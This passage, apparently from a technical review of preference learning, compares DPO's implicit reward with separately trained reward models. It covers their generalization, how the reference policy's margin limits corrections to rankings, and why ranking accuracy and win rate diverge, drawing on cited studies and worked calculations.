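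The token-level analysis also shows why the absolute level of an implicit reward means little. Averaged over the reference policy's own responses, the implicit reward equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is zero at the start of training and negative once the model differs from the reference policy. If developers first fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses, those responses become typical of it, so their average implicit reward has to fall during DPO, which is another route to likelihood displacement. In the paper's summarization runs, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell when DPO followed such fine-tuning, but the implicit rewards of chosen responses stayed above zero without it.

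### Scoring unlabelled prompts and responses

A separate scorer is useful in practice because it can turn unlabelled text into training data. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) divides the error of a policy trained on preferences into three parts. The first is error in the estimated reward, which affects every method. The second comes from estimating an average over all responses to a prompt from only a few, and the third from estimating an average over all prompts from a limited set.

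DPO works with the responses in the dataset, usually two per prompt. With a reward model, developers can reduce two sources of error without collecting more human labels. They can sample as many new responses as their compute budget allows, which reduces the error from having few responses. They can also add unlabelled prompts, which reduces the error from having few prompts. These are easy to get, and one public collection has a million of them from real users.

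Li and colleagues tested this on contextual bandits, simple decision problems in which a policy chooses one action for each situation. Training on new responses and new prompts generalized better than training on the preference data alone, even when the policy and the reward model used the same good features, so the advantage didn't come from giving the reward model better features.

The paper's argument is weaker for data far from the reference policy. The error bound uses the largest reward error over all prompts and responses, which, according to the paper, should vanish as the preference dataset grows. But it may not vanish if the added responses are ones the policy would never write. A reward model can then stay wrong about the policy's own responses, and sampling more of them makes the estimate more precise without correcting the reward error.

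*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that a learned reward model depends on the policy that generated its training responses, even with unlimited data. In the earlier example, labellers preferred A to B, B to C and A to C 73 per cent of the time each. If most of the data compare A with B and B with C, the fitted reward gap between A and C is close to 2. If most of the data compare A with C directly, it is close to 1. A reward model trained on one policy's responses may therefore be out of date for the next policy, and in the paper developers are expected to retrain it after each round.

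The extra scorer can also be a preference model, which takes two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer, so it can represent the 73 per cent figures exactly. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) trains such a model on labelled pairs of behaviour segments, then uses it to label unlabelled pairs. A preference model also has to extrapolate, and it can do so badly. The one in this paper needed an extra penalty to make it smooth, because without one its predictions could vary significantly between two almost identical segments.

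### The information objection

A reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO contains no human judgements that the pairs lack. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) bases this objection on the data processing inequality, which states that processing data can lose information about their source but can't create any. If the labels compare only responses A and B, and the policy then writes response C, the reward model's score for C depends on those labels and on the model's design and earlier training, but not on any human judgement of C.

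They also prove that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model first does not change the resulting policy. The simplest case has no reference policy and assumes that the reward model can represent exactly those reward functions that equal the log-probabilities of some available policy. Fitting the reward model to the pairs picks the function in that set that makes the observed preferences most likely. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that best balances this reward against randomness, which is the policy whose log-probabilities equal the reward. Fitting the policy directly to the pairs gives the same policy, regardless of the number of pairs or their coverage. With a reference policy, DPO and the two-stage method also agree, provided the model can represent DPO's exact optimum.

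Experiments contradict this prediction. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and tried to make the two methods as similar as possible. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, used the same pairs and added only one linear layer. They trained both policies with DPO. The first learned from the human-labelled pairs. For the second, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the starting policy, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the best and the worst.

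With GPT-4o as judge, the policy trained on fresh samples won more comparisons after the same number of training steps. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points across preference datasets of different sizes. A round of training on fresh samples also improved a policy already trained with DPO on the human labels, without any new human labels. The policy therefore benefited from the reward model, although both had learned from the same data.

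Two further experiments narrowed down the possible reasons. In the first, nearly tripling the number of prompts for the fresh samples barely changed the win rate, so the benefit that Li and colleagues predict from unlabelled prompts was small in this task. The second tested whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. It replaced the human-labelled summaries, which came from many different policies, with samples from the starting model alone, labelled by GPT-4o. A round of training on fresh samples still improved the DPO policy.

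### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response can be simpler than writing one. In a maze, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every point. If the rule for judging is simpler, and if neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, then training a good reward model may take fewer preference pairs than training a good policy.

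On this view, the reward model still adds no information. The two-stage method has an advantage because it first finds a fairly simple reward function, then considers only policies that are optimal for it. DPO searches among all policies, including those that fit the same pairs but correspond to complicated and implausible rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO-style fitting would give the same answer as the two-stage method if it could search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, again assuming that the model can represent the relevant optimum. They don't know how to impose that limit directly.

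On this account, DPO's implicit Q-function doesn't help, because fitting it directly from preference pairs is harder than fitting a reward function. A reward function can be simple, but the Q-function derived from it has to account for everything that might follow each token. Converting the Q-function into a policy takes only a softmax, while deriving either one from the reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

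Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They used best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked responses nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

They then designed two tasks in which judging should not be much easier than writing, so the advantage of fresh samples should disappear. The first was to write two-word summaries, which takes hardly any planning. The round on fresh samples raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. The second task kept normal summaries but replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference. A judge would need to know the reference text for each post, and anyone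 who knew it could copy it. Fresh samples gave no improvement on this task. A further pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the model still had room to improve.

Both results match the prediction, but the ROUGE-L result has a simpler explanation. A reward model isn't given the human-written reference, so it may have been a poor scorer, which wouldn't help under any theory. The two-word task is better evidence, although shortening the summaries also left less room for any method to improve. The theory also predicts that the gap should vanish with unlimited preference data, which the experiments couldn't test.

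*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) supports the reply with a theoretical example. When the true reward is sparse, meaning it depends on only a few features, the two-stage method can need far fewer labelled pairs than DPO to recover a good reward, because DPO's policy has to learn a more complicated function than the reward model does. Methods with equal information can therefore perform differently when data is limited. However, Razin, Lin and colleagues point out in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) that the example relies on unusual reward models and on an estimation method tailored to the true reward. The ICML 2026 version of *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also lists cases in which DPO does better than the two-stage method, depending on what each model cannot represent.

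Razin, Lin and colleagues prove that a model's implicit reward can rank responses accurately even if the model rarely generates good ones. They therefore object to one use of the argument, several researchers' suggestion that DPO's implicit reward ranks responses less accurately than a reward model because it has to learn to generate good responses as well as recognize them. For an implicit reward to score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the total probability of correct answers need not rise by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy's chance of writing a correct answer is 10⁻³⁰, the trained model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still have practically no chance of writing a correct one.

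One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every network. Researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia on pairs of a correct and an incorrect route. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for a reward model, but the policy produced no correct routes.

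The experiment measures ranking accuracy, so it leaves open whether learning a reward model first leads to a better policy. Razin, Lin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may explain why the two-stage method often produces better policies. In the cycle task, DPO learned to judge responses but not to generate good ones.

### How well the two kinds of reward generalize

Most comparisons measure accuracy on preference pairs that neither scorer saw in training. For the implicit reward, this is the reward accuracy from the previous section, which is based on the relative margin. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of scorer from three instruction-tuned models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained each scorer on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs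 from that dataset and on five other datasets.

On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the separate reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52 per cent of the experiments, so neither had an advantage. On the other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90 per cent of them. The differences were modest, with the implicit reward's accuracy dropping by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most.

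These datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time, using the 2-billion-parameter model.

- For a shift in prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.
- For a shift in responses, they trained on UltraFeedback and kept its prompts for the test, but used new responses from two versions of Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4 as labeller.

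DPO's implicit reward did worse than the reward model in both tests. The test with shifted responses more closely resembles preference data from a distant source, because the scorer has to judge another model's writing.

Rafailov and colleagues asked in 2023 whether DPO could use unlabelled prompts by labelling responses with its own implicit reward. Lin and colleagues found that it could, but that a reward model did better. After two rounds of labelling, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 to 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward and to 13.9 per cent with the reward model.

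Swamy and colleagues found that a separate reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward even on held-out pairs from the training distribution. They also tested a scorer that adds up a policy's log-probabilities, as the implicit reward does, but doesn't subtract those of the reference policy. Its accuracy fell between the other two. The three ranked in the same order in best-of-N sampling when N was large. They attribute this to policies being harder to learn, the explanation that the cycle experiment calls into question.

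Razin, Lin and colleagues offer another cause: the implicit reward depends too heavily on the exact words in a response. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, its hidden representation, and a reward model computes its score from the vector $h$ for the whole response. If training changes only the final layer, one step on a pair changes the score of some other response, with vector $\bar h$, in proportion to

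$$\langle \bar h,\; h_w - h_l \rangle$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ belong to the chosen and rejected responses, and the brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. These vectors tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains too.

The change in a new response's implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the training response and one from the new response. Matching tokens raise the new response's implicit reward if their contexts are similar. Different tokens can lower it, particularly if either could have appeared in the other's place, because raising the probability of one leaves less for the other. Raising the probability of one wording can therefore lower the implicit reward of another wording with the same meaning.

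The effect is easiest to see with one-token responses. The final layer has separate weights for each token in the vocabulary. A DPO step on a pair changes only the weights of the chosen and rejected tokens, because the normalizing sum cancels in the difference of log-probabilities. If two tokens appear in no training pair, their implicit rewards stay equal throughout training, so accuracy on such pairs stays at 50 per cent. A reward model can rank them correctly if their hidden representations are informative. This case is simplified, because real training also changes the representations.

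In a controlled experiment, Razin, Lin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with various statements. They marked four responses expressing agreement as chosen and four expressing disagreement as rejected. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers reworded the responses, the reward model remained perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2 per cent of the time. Simply failing to generalize would have given about 50 per cent, so training had pushed the implicit rewards of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

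They then used real preference data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training data | Test pairs | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
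| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The gap is largest in the fifth row, where the subject is still mathematics but the wording differs from the training data, and the implicit reward's accuracy is close to chance. In the third row, however, where the subject changes completely, the implicit reward beats the reward model by 10 points. Razin, Lin and colleagues don't have an explanation for that advantage.

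They also tested two other differences between the scorers. A reward model uses the representation of the complete response, while the implicit reward also depends on representations of unfinished responses. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, which a reward model does not do. Training reward models on unfinished responses did not account for the gap, and neither did removing the reference policy from the implicit reward. The reference policy may still contribute to the gap, since Swamy and colleagues found lower accuracy with it than without it.

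Lin and colleagues and Razin, Lin and colleagues disagree about whether a separate reward model does better on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and about whether it does better on unfamiliar data in general. Both find that it does better when the responses come in a different form. A developer who trains on another model's text and then scores the new model's own responses faces this kind of change, so the reward model is probably the safer scorer there. When the task changes from chat to mathematics, the evidence suggests that the reward model is the worse scorer.

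### A better scorer and a better policy

One result in the original DPO paper seems to contradict the case for a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO and PPO policies to summarize Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for PPO. With slightly more random sampling, the figures were 31 and 23 per cent. PPO had also trained on unlabeled Reddit prompts that DPO did not use.

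Lin and colleagues tested the same shift, from Reddit posts to news articles, and found the reward model more accurate than the implicit reward. The two findings are compatible because one is about ranking existing summaries and the other is about writing new ones. The quality of a policy trained with PPO depends on the accuracy of its reward model, but also on how well PPO optimizes the score and whether the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Apart from accuracy, Razin, Lin and colleagues note that the reward model's scores are more widely spaced than implicit rewards, which earlier work linked to easier reinforcement learning.

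The news result also comes from comparing particular training runs. PPO already did slightly worse than DPO on Reddit posts, and Rafailov and colleagues call the news figures initial evidence. Swamy and colleagues used one optimizer for both methods and carefully tuned the DPO baseline. The policy that learned from a reward model's scores did better than that baseline, but they evaluated it on Reddit posts, not news.

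## How the reference policy weakens the training signal

A model trained with DPO often ranks responses wrongly even on pairs it was trained on. The most direct cause is that the loss depends on the model's margin relative to the reference policy's, so the loss can become small before the ranking is right. The more strongly the reference policy favours the rejected response, the smaller the loss must become before the model ranks the pair correctly.

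### The loss at which a ranking flips

Suppose the reference policy favours the rejected response by $c$ nats, so the reference margin is $-c$. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With a reference margin of $-c$, the loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta(\Delta_\theta + c))$, which falls as the policy margin $\Delta_\theta$ rises. The ranking flips at a policy margin of zero, where the loss equals $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. The policy margin is therefore positive when the loss is below this value and negative when it is above.

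The table works this out for a beta of 0.1. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693.

| Reference policy's error, $c$ | Loss at which the ranking flips | Implied share preferring the chosen response | Gradient weight at that point | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 73% | 0.27 | 1 |
| 50 nats | 0.0067 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 56 |
| 100 nats | 0.000045 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 8,100 |

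To correct an error of 10 nats, training has to cut the loss by a little more than half. For 50 nats, it has to cut the loss by a factor of about 100, and for 100 nats by a factor of about 15,000.

The last column comes from a simplified model in which one pair trains alone and the gradient of its policy margin keeps the same length. The relative margin then grows at a rate proportional to the gradient weight, so the time it takes to reach $c$ nats is proportional to

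$$c + \frac{e^{\beta c} - 1}{\beta}$$

The exponential term dominates once $\beta c$ exceeds about 2. In a real training run, other pairs also change the margin, so the column is only a rough guide to how steeply the difficulty rises.

Errors of this size are common. In Anthropic's dataset, Chen and colleagues found reference margins of several hundred nats in both directions. In one of the hardest pairs, the user says they will check whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The chosen response is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference policy, a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, gives the rejected response a log-probability 458 nats higher, largely because it is much shorter. At a beta of 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the ranking flipped.

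The reference policy is more likely to make large errors on pairs from another source. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compares UltraFeedback's original responses with responses the model generated for the same dataset. The reference margins of the model's own responses were closer to zero on average and varied less. The wider spread for the original responses also includes large margins in the right direction, but those pairs need no correction.

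IPO has a similar limit. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference policy's error exceeds IPO's target for the relative margin (5 nats at a beta of 0.1), a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly.

### Premature satisfaction

Yuan and colleagues call the corresponding effect on the gradient "premature satisfaction". Once the relative margin turns positive, the gradient weight falls below one half and keeps shrinking as that margin grows, even if the policy margin is still negative. In their example, the pair worked through earlier, the weight has fallen to 0.119 while the model still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response.

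A limiting case shows the effect in its purest form. Yang, Zhang and colleagues divide the DPO loss by beta and let beta grow without bound, which gives

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\beta} \to \max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_\theta)$$

In this limit the loss is zero as soon as the policy margin exceeds the reference margin. If the reference margin is −3, a policy margin of −2.9 is enough.

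The effect is much milder at the values of beta that developers use. Yuan and colleagues used a beta of 0.01 in their direct test of the idea. At that value, the weight falls to 0.119 only when the relative margin reaches 200 nats, and a pair with a reference margin of −3 would still have a weight of 0.49 when the policy first ranked it correctly. Premature satisfaction could have mattered in their test only for pairs that the reference policy misranked by roughly a hundred nats or more.

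One test trained Llama-3-8B for one pass over UltraFeedback. After training, DPO ranked 55.9 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, while clipped-reference DPO, which ignores negative reference margins, ranked 60.4 per cent correctly. Negative reference margins therefore account for some of DPO's wrong rankings, but clipped-reference DPO still ranked about two fifths of the pairs incorrectly.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that policies can become trapped in the region where the policy margin is above the reference margin but below zero. For a pair with a single label, the region only slows training, because the pair's gradient weight is positive at every finite margin and gradient descent on that pair alone would eventually leave the region. If raters disagree about the pair, training can converge there, but it has then reached the optimum of the DPO objective.

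### Rankings before and after training

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of a range of open models on six preference datasets. The four preference-tuned models (Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Tulu 2 DPO 7B and Zephyr 7B DPO) scored below 60 per cent on most of the datasets. Each ranked 46 to 47 per cent of Anthropic's test pairs correctly. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their probability and can push accuracy below 50 per cent. Dividing each log-probability by response length raised the models' accuracy on these pairs to 51 to 53 per cent, but nobody knows how to sample from a model according to these adjusted probabilities.

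Two of these models were also tested before DPO. Accuracy on Anthropic's test pairs went from 46.7 to 46.1 per cent for Tulu 2 and from 46.2 to 46.5 per cent for Zephyr. Each figure comes from 1,000 pairs, so these differences are well within sampling error. The models did much better on one synthetic dataset, where several exceeded 90 per cent after the length adjustment. Models without any preference training did about as well there, so DPO doesn't explain the high accuracy.

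These models may never have trained on the test pairs, so their low scores could reflect poor generalization. To check rankings on training data, Chen and colleagues ran DPO on Anthropic's dataset with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using three random seeds each. They followed 1,000 training pairs and recorded whether the reference policy and the current model ranked each pair correctly.

In one Pythia run, the training loss fell throughout, but when the validation loss reached its minimum, the model had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from larger relative margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Rankings improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise, by which point a developer would normally have stopped training.

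Chen and colleagues attribute DPO's underfitting mainly to the reference margin. At the best checkpoint, most of the pairs that the model ranked correctly were ones that the reference policy had also ranked correctly. Their list of hard pairs suggests that there is another cause as well. Three of these pairs, with reference errors of 458, 423 and 419 nats, had average losses of 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95 at the best checkpoint. All three losses are above the starting value of 0.693, which suggests a negative relative margin, meaning that the model had moved towards the rejected response during training.

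Premature satisfaction can't explain these three cases. The VPN pair's loss of 3.05 corresponds to a gradient weight of about 0.95, nearly the maximum, so DPO was still weighting its correction heavily. Updates from other pairs must have outweighed that correction, perhaps by making long or elaborate responses less likely in general. These examples show that a pair can stay wrong while its gradient weight is high, but three hand-picked examples can't show how common this is.

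### A fault or the intended effect?

Whether DPO should correct a given pair depends on how strongly people prefer the chosen response. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer it, the expected loss at a relative margin $m$ is

$$-\alpha \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-\alpha) \log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

Its derivative is $\beta(\sigma(\beta m) - \alpha)$, which is zero when $\sigma(\beta m) = \alpha$. The best relative margin is therefore $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, and adding the reference margin gives the exact optimum quoted earlier.

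With 70 per cent of raters in agreement and a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy's margin, the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, is 8.5 nats higher than the reference policy's. If the reference margin is −5 nats, the optimal margin is +3.5 and the ranking is correct. If the reference margin is −20 nats, the optimal margin is −11.5, so the optimal policy still gives the rejected response about 100,000 times the probability of the chosen one. The table shows the largest reference error that the exact optimum can correct.

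| Raters who prefer the chosen response | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41 nats | 4.1 nats | 0.8 nats |
| 70% | 85 nats | 8.5 nats | 1.7 nats |
| 80% | 139 nats | 13.9 nats | 2.8 nats |
| 90% | 220 nats | 22 nats | 4.4 nats |
| 99% | 460 nats | 46 nats | 9.2 nats |

The formula resembles Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. The reference margin acts as the prior log-odds, the raters supply the evidence, and beta determines how much the evidence counts. On this reading, nothing has gone wrong with the 20-nat pair, because a developer who sets beta to 0.1 has chosen to let the reference policy override a 70 per cent majority when it favours the other response that strongly. Even Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this outcome the optimal trade-off when reinforcement learning produces it. Wills and colleagues' accuracy measure also counts this preference as correctly predicted,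 because the relative margin is positive.

Resistance to the labels can also be useful when the labels are wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may amplify noise if the reference policy ranks a pair correctly and the label does not. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that keeps full weight on pairs whose labels match the model's ranking and corrects only the others. In simulations with randomly flipped labels, the method's relative error in estimating the true preferences was 0.381, against 0.632 for DPO. When the chance of a flip depended on the features of the responses, the errors were 0.526 and 0.666.

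This is only indirect evidence of the reference policy's influence, because the method relies on the judgement of the model being trained. DPO's own weighting does the opposite, giving a pair more weight when the model's implicit rewards contradict its label. The reference margin limits how far the optimum moves, but it doesn't reduce the weight of a mislabelled pair at the start of training.

The Bayesian reading is least convincing for long responses. A prior should reflect a belief about quality, but a margin of 458 nats in favour of "You're welcome." mostly reflects a difference in length. Outweighing that margin at a beta of 0.1 would require all but about one in 10²⁰ raters to prefer the longer response. Developers also rarely choose beta as a measure of trust in the prior. Both Chen and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues picked it by searching over a few values.

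Trained models also seem to fall well short of the exact optimum. Chen and colleagues estimated the optimum's ranking accuracy on pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which four people rated each pair. For Zephyr 7B DPO, the median estimate over several values of beta was 99 per cent, but the model's actual accuracy was 42 per cent. Across the four preference-tuned models, the gap between the median estimate and the actual accuracy ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

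These estimates are probably too high. They are based on 99.9 per cent of people agreeing whenever all four raters did, which moves the optimum by 69 nats at a beta of 0.1. But if only 80 per cent of people prefer the better response, four raters will still all choose it 41 per cent of the time, and the optimum should then move by 13.9 nats.

The lowest estimate for Zephyr, 90 per cent, is also hard to reconcile with the formula. The largest beta in the calculation was 10, at which even a unanimous pair moves by only 0.69 nats. Zephyr's starting point ranked about 42 per cent of the pairs correctly, so to reach 90 per cent, it would have to have misranked nearly half of all pairs by less than 0.69 nats. The experiments on training pairs are better evidence that DPO stops early, although Anthropic's dataset has only one label per pair, which isn't enough to locate the true optimum.

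DPO is therefore meant to pull the model towards the reference policy, and a wrong ranking alone does not show that DPO has failed. A wrong ranking is a fault when the reference margin reflects length or an unfamiliar style, or when training stops before the model reaches the optimum of the DPO objective.

### Do pairs from another source have vanishing gradients?

A stronger claim is that DPO cannot learn from responses that the reference policy would never write. *P²-DPO* argues for it in three steps:

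1. The implicit reward of the chosen response is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x))$, so it goes to infinity as the denominator goes to zero.
2. An infinite implicit reward makes the relative margin infinite.
3. The gradient weight then falls to zero, and the pair contributes nothing.

The trained model and the reference policy assign a response the same probability when training starts, even if it is 10⁻⁵⁰, so every preference pair starts with a weight of one half. By the time a pair's weight falls, the model has already learned something from it. It is therefore a mistake to let the reference probability shrink while holding the trained model's probability fixed.

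Yang, Zhang and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that the gradient is small if the reference margin is negative enough. The gradient's weight depends on the relative margin, which is zero when the reference and policy margins are both −500.

In the gradient, the weight multiplies the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which tends to be larger for unlikely text. Raising the logit of a token with probability $p$ by a small amount raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times that amount. This factor is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99, but 0.999 for a token with probability 0.001. A response full of surprising tokens therefore gets a stronger direct update than one the model already expects.

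*P²-DPO* also argues that the KL penalty becomes infinite when the trained model writes something outside the reference policy's range. This is true only if the reference probability is exactly zero. A language model's softmax gives every token some probability, so the penalty can be large but stays finite. Suppose the reference policy gives a response a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the trained model writes it half the time. The KL divergence is then about 34 nats, so at a beta of 0.1 the penalty is 3.4 units of reward. For the optimal policy to write it that often, the response's reward would have to exceed that of the alternatives by 6.9, which means 99.9 per cent of raters would prefer it to any one alternative.

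Experiments with rejected responses also suggest that improbable text can be useful for training. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write code. The chosen responses were verified solutions from GPT-4o, and the rejected ones were incorrect programs from various models. For each source of rejected programs, they sampled a fixed set of candidates and then selected either the less likely or the more likely ones under the reference policy. The less likely programs produced a better model for every source. When the rejected programs came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model trained with the less likely ones solved 63.14 per cent of held-out problems, compared with 61.88 per cent for the model trained with the more likely ones.

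The difference is small, and the experiment varied only the rejected responses, while *P²-DPO* mainly concerns the chosen ones. An unlikely rejected response also makes the reference margin more positive, so the reference policy is more likely to rank the pair correctly before training. But if distance from the reference policy removed the training signal, training with the less likely programs should have given worse results.

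### Large gains that never reach the output

A model can learn from a very unlikely response and still never write it, because training changes log-probabilities while sampling depends on probabilities. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, using a simplified model where each response has its own score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They assume that changing one response's score leaves the other scores almost unchanged.

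The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the probability of a response is proportional to one over that probability, so it is enormous for a rare response. But the softmax changes a rare response's probability very little for a given change in score, and the two effects cancel. A DPO step therefore changes the score of a response by an amount that depends on the gradient weight and not on how likely the response is. The resulting change in probability is

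$$\Delta\pi(y_i) = \gamma\, \pi(y_i)\Big(w_i - \sum_j w_j\, \pi(y_j)\Big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant that includes the learning rate. The term $w_i$ adds up the pushes on response $y_i$ from all its pairs, which are positive where $y_i$ is chosen and negative where it is rejected. The sum is the average push over the model's own responses. A response becomes more likely if its push is above this average, but the change is proportional to its current probability.

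Suppose a chosen response starts with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ and gains 30 nats, while the rejected response's probability stays the same. At a beta of 0.1, the loss on the pair falls from 0.693 to 0.049 and the gradient weight falls to 0.047, so the pair has little further effect on training. The chosen response has become about ten trillion times as likely, but its probability is still only about 10⁻⁴⁷, so the model would almost never generate it.

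If a gain of 30 nats is spread evenly over a 100-token response, each token gains 0.3 nats and becomes 1.35 times as likely. A first token with a probability of 0.001 rises only to 0.00135. The model still almost always starts with a different token, so it rarely uses what it learned about the rest of the response.

Real networks share parameters between responses, so the gain can spread to similar text that the model does write. This is how pairs from another source can improve a model's outputs even though it never reproduces them. The spread can also do harm. Ma and colleagues make the opposite criticism to *P²-DPO*, arguing that DPO pushes too hard on responses the model rarely writes. In their simulations, when the pairs covered the response space evenly, the strongest pushes could fall far from both the model's typical responses and the best ones. PPO's updates stayed more concentrated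 because PPO learns from responses in proportion to how often the model produces them. When the simulated data came from the model itself, the two methods behaved similarly.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues study why ranking accuracy stays low, but they don't recommend it as a measure of model quality. Suppose a model responds to the prompt in the VPN pair with "You're welcome." 1 per cent of the time and otherwise gives a helpful answer, worded in any of 10⁴⁰ equally likely ways. Each helpful answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, so the model ranks "You're welcome." above every one of them. Its ranking accuracy is zero on pairs where a helpful answer is preferred to "You're welcome.", even though 99 per cent of its responses are helpful.

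Ranking accuracy can also overstate a model's quality when the model ranks two responses correctly but would write neither. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that, among evaluations based on preference data, only those of the win-rate type account for both what people prefer and how often the model produces each response. Ranking accuracy ignores how often the model produces them, so it treats a pair the same way however unlikely its responses are. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

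Chen and colleagues found in two experiments that the two measures rise together only near the reference policy. In the first, they tracked Pythia 2.8B through one pass of DPO and had GPT-4 compare its responses with the reference policy's on 500 prompts. The win rate began to fall while the loss on test data was still improving. But the win rate only varied between about 63 and 66 per cent, and with 500 prompts the standard error of each figure is about 2 points.

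The second experiment gives firmer evidence because its win rates ranged more widely, from about 60 to 85 per cent. Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference margin in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2 and trained a separate model for each value. A factor of 0 removes the reference policy from the loss, and 1 gives ordinary DPO. At factors of 1.25 and above, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. At lower factors, the models moved further from their starting point and the two measures diverged. Weakening the reference term can therefore correct more rankings but produce worse responses. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the model's ability to write well, which it acquired mainly in pre-training.

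*AMaPO* (2025) uses ranking accuracy as its main measure, relying on Chen and colleagues' results to argue that ranking accuracy predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence. But Chen and colleagues measured how far the model's parameters had moved, so their results don't show at what KL divergence the prediction stops working.

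## Responses that the preference data does not cover

A model can rank every training pair correctly, reach the lowest possible DPO loss and still write bad responses. The loss depends only on the responses in the pairs, which are a tiny share of what the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a preference dataset usually compares two of them for each prompt.

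### What the pairs leave undetermined

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B equal probability, 80 per cent of labellers prefer A to B, and no label mentions C. With a beta of 1, the expected DPO loss is lowest when A is exactly four times as likely as B. For A, B and C respectively, probabilities of 0.56, 0.14 and 0.30 meet that condition, and so do 0.04, 0.01 and 0.95. As *C2-DPO* (2025) points out, each pair gives one equation for two unknown probabilities. The original objective has a single best policy here, but finding it requires the reward of C, about which the labels contain no information.

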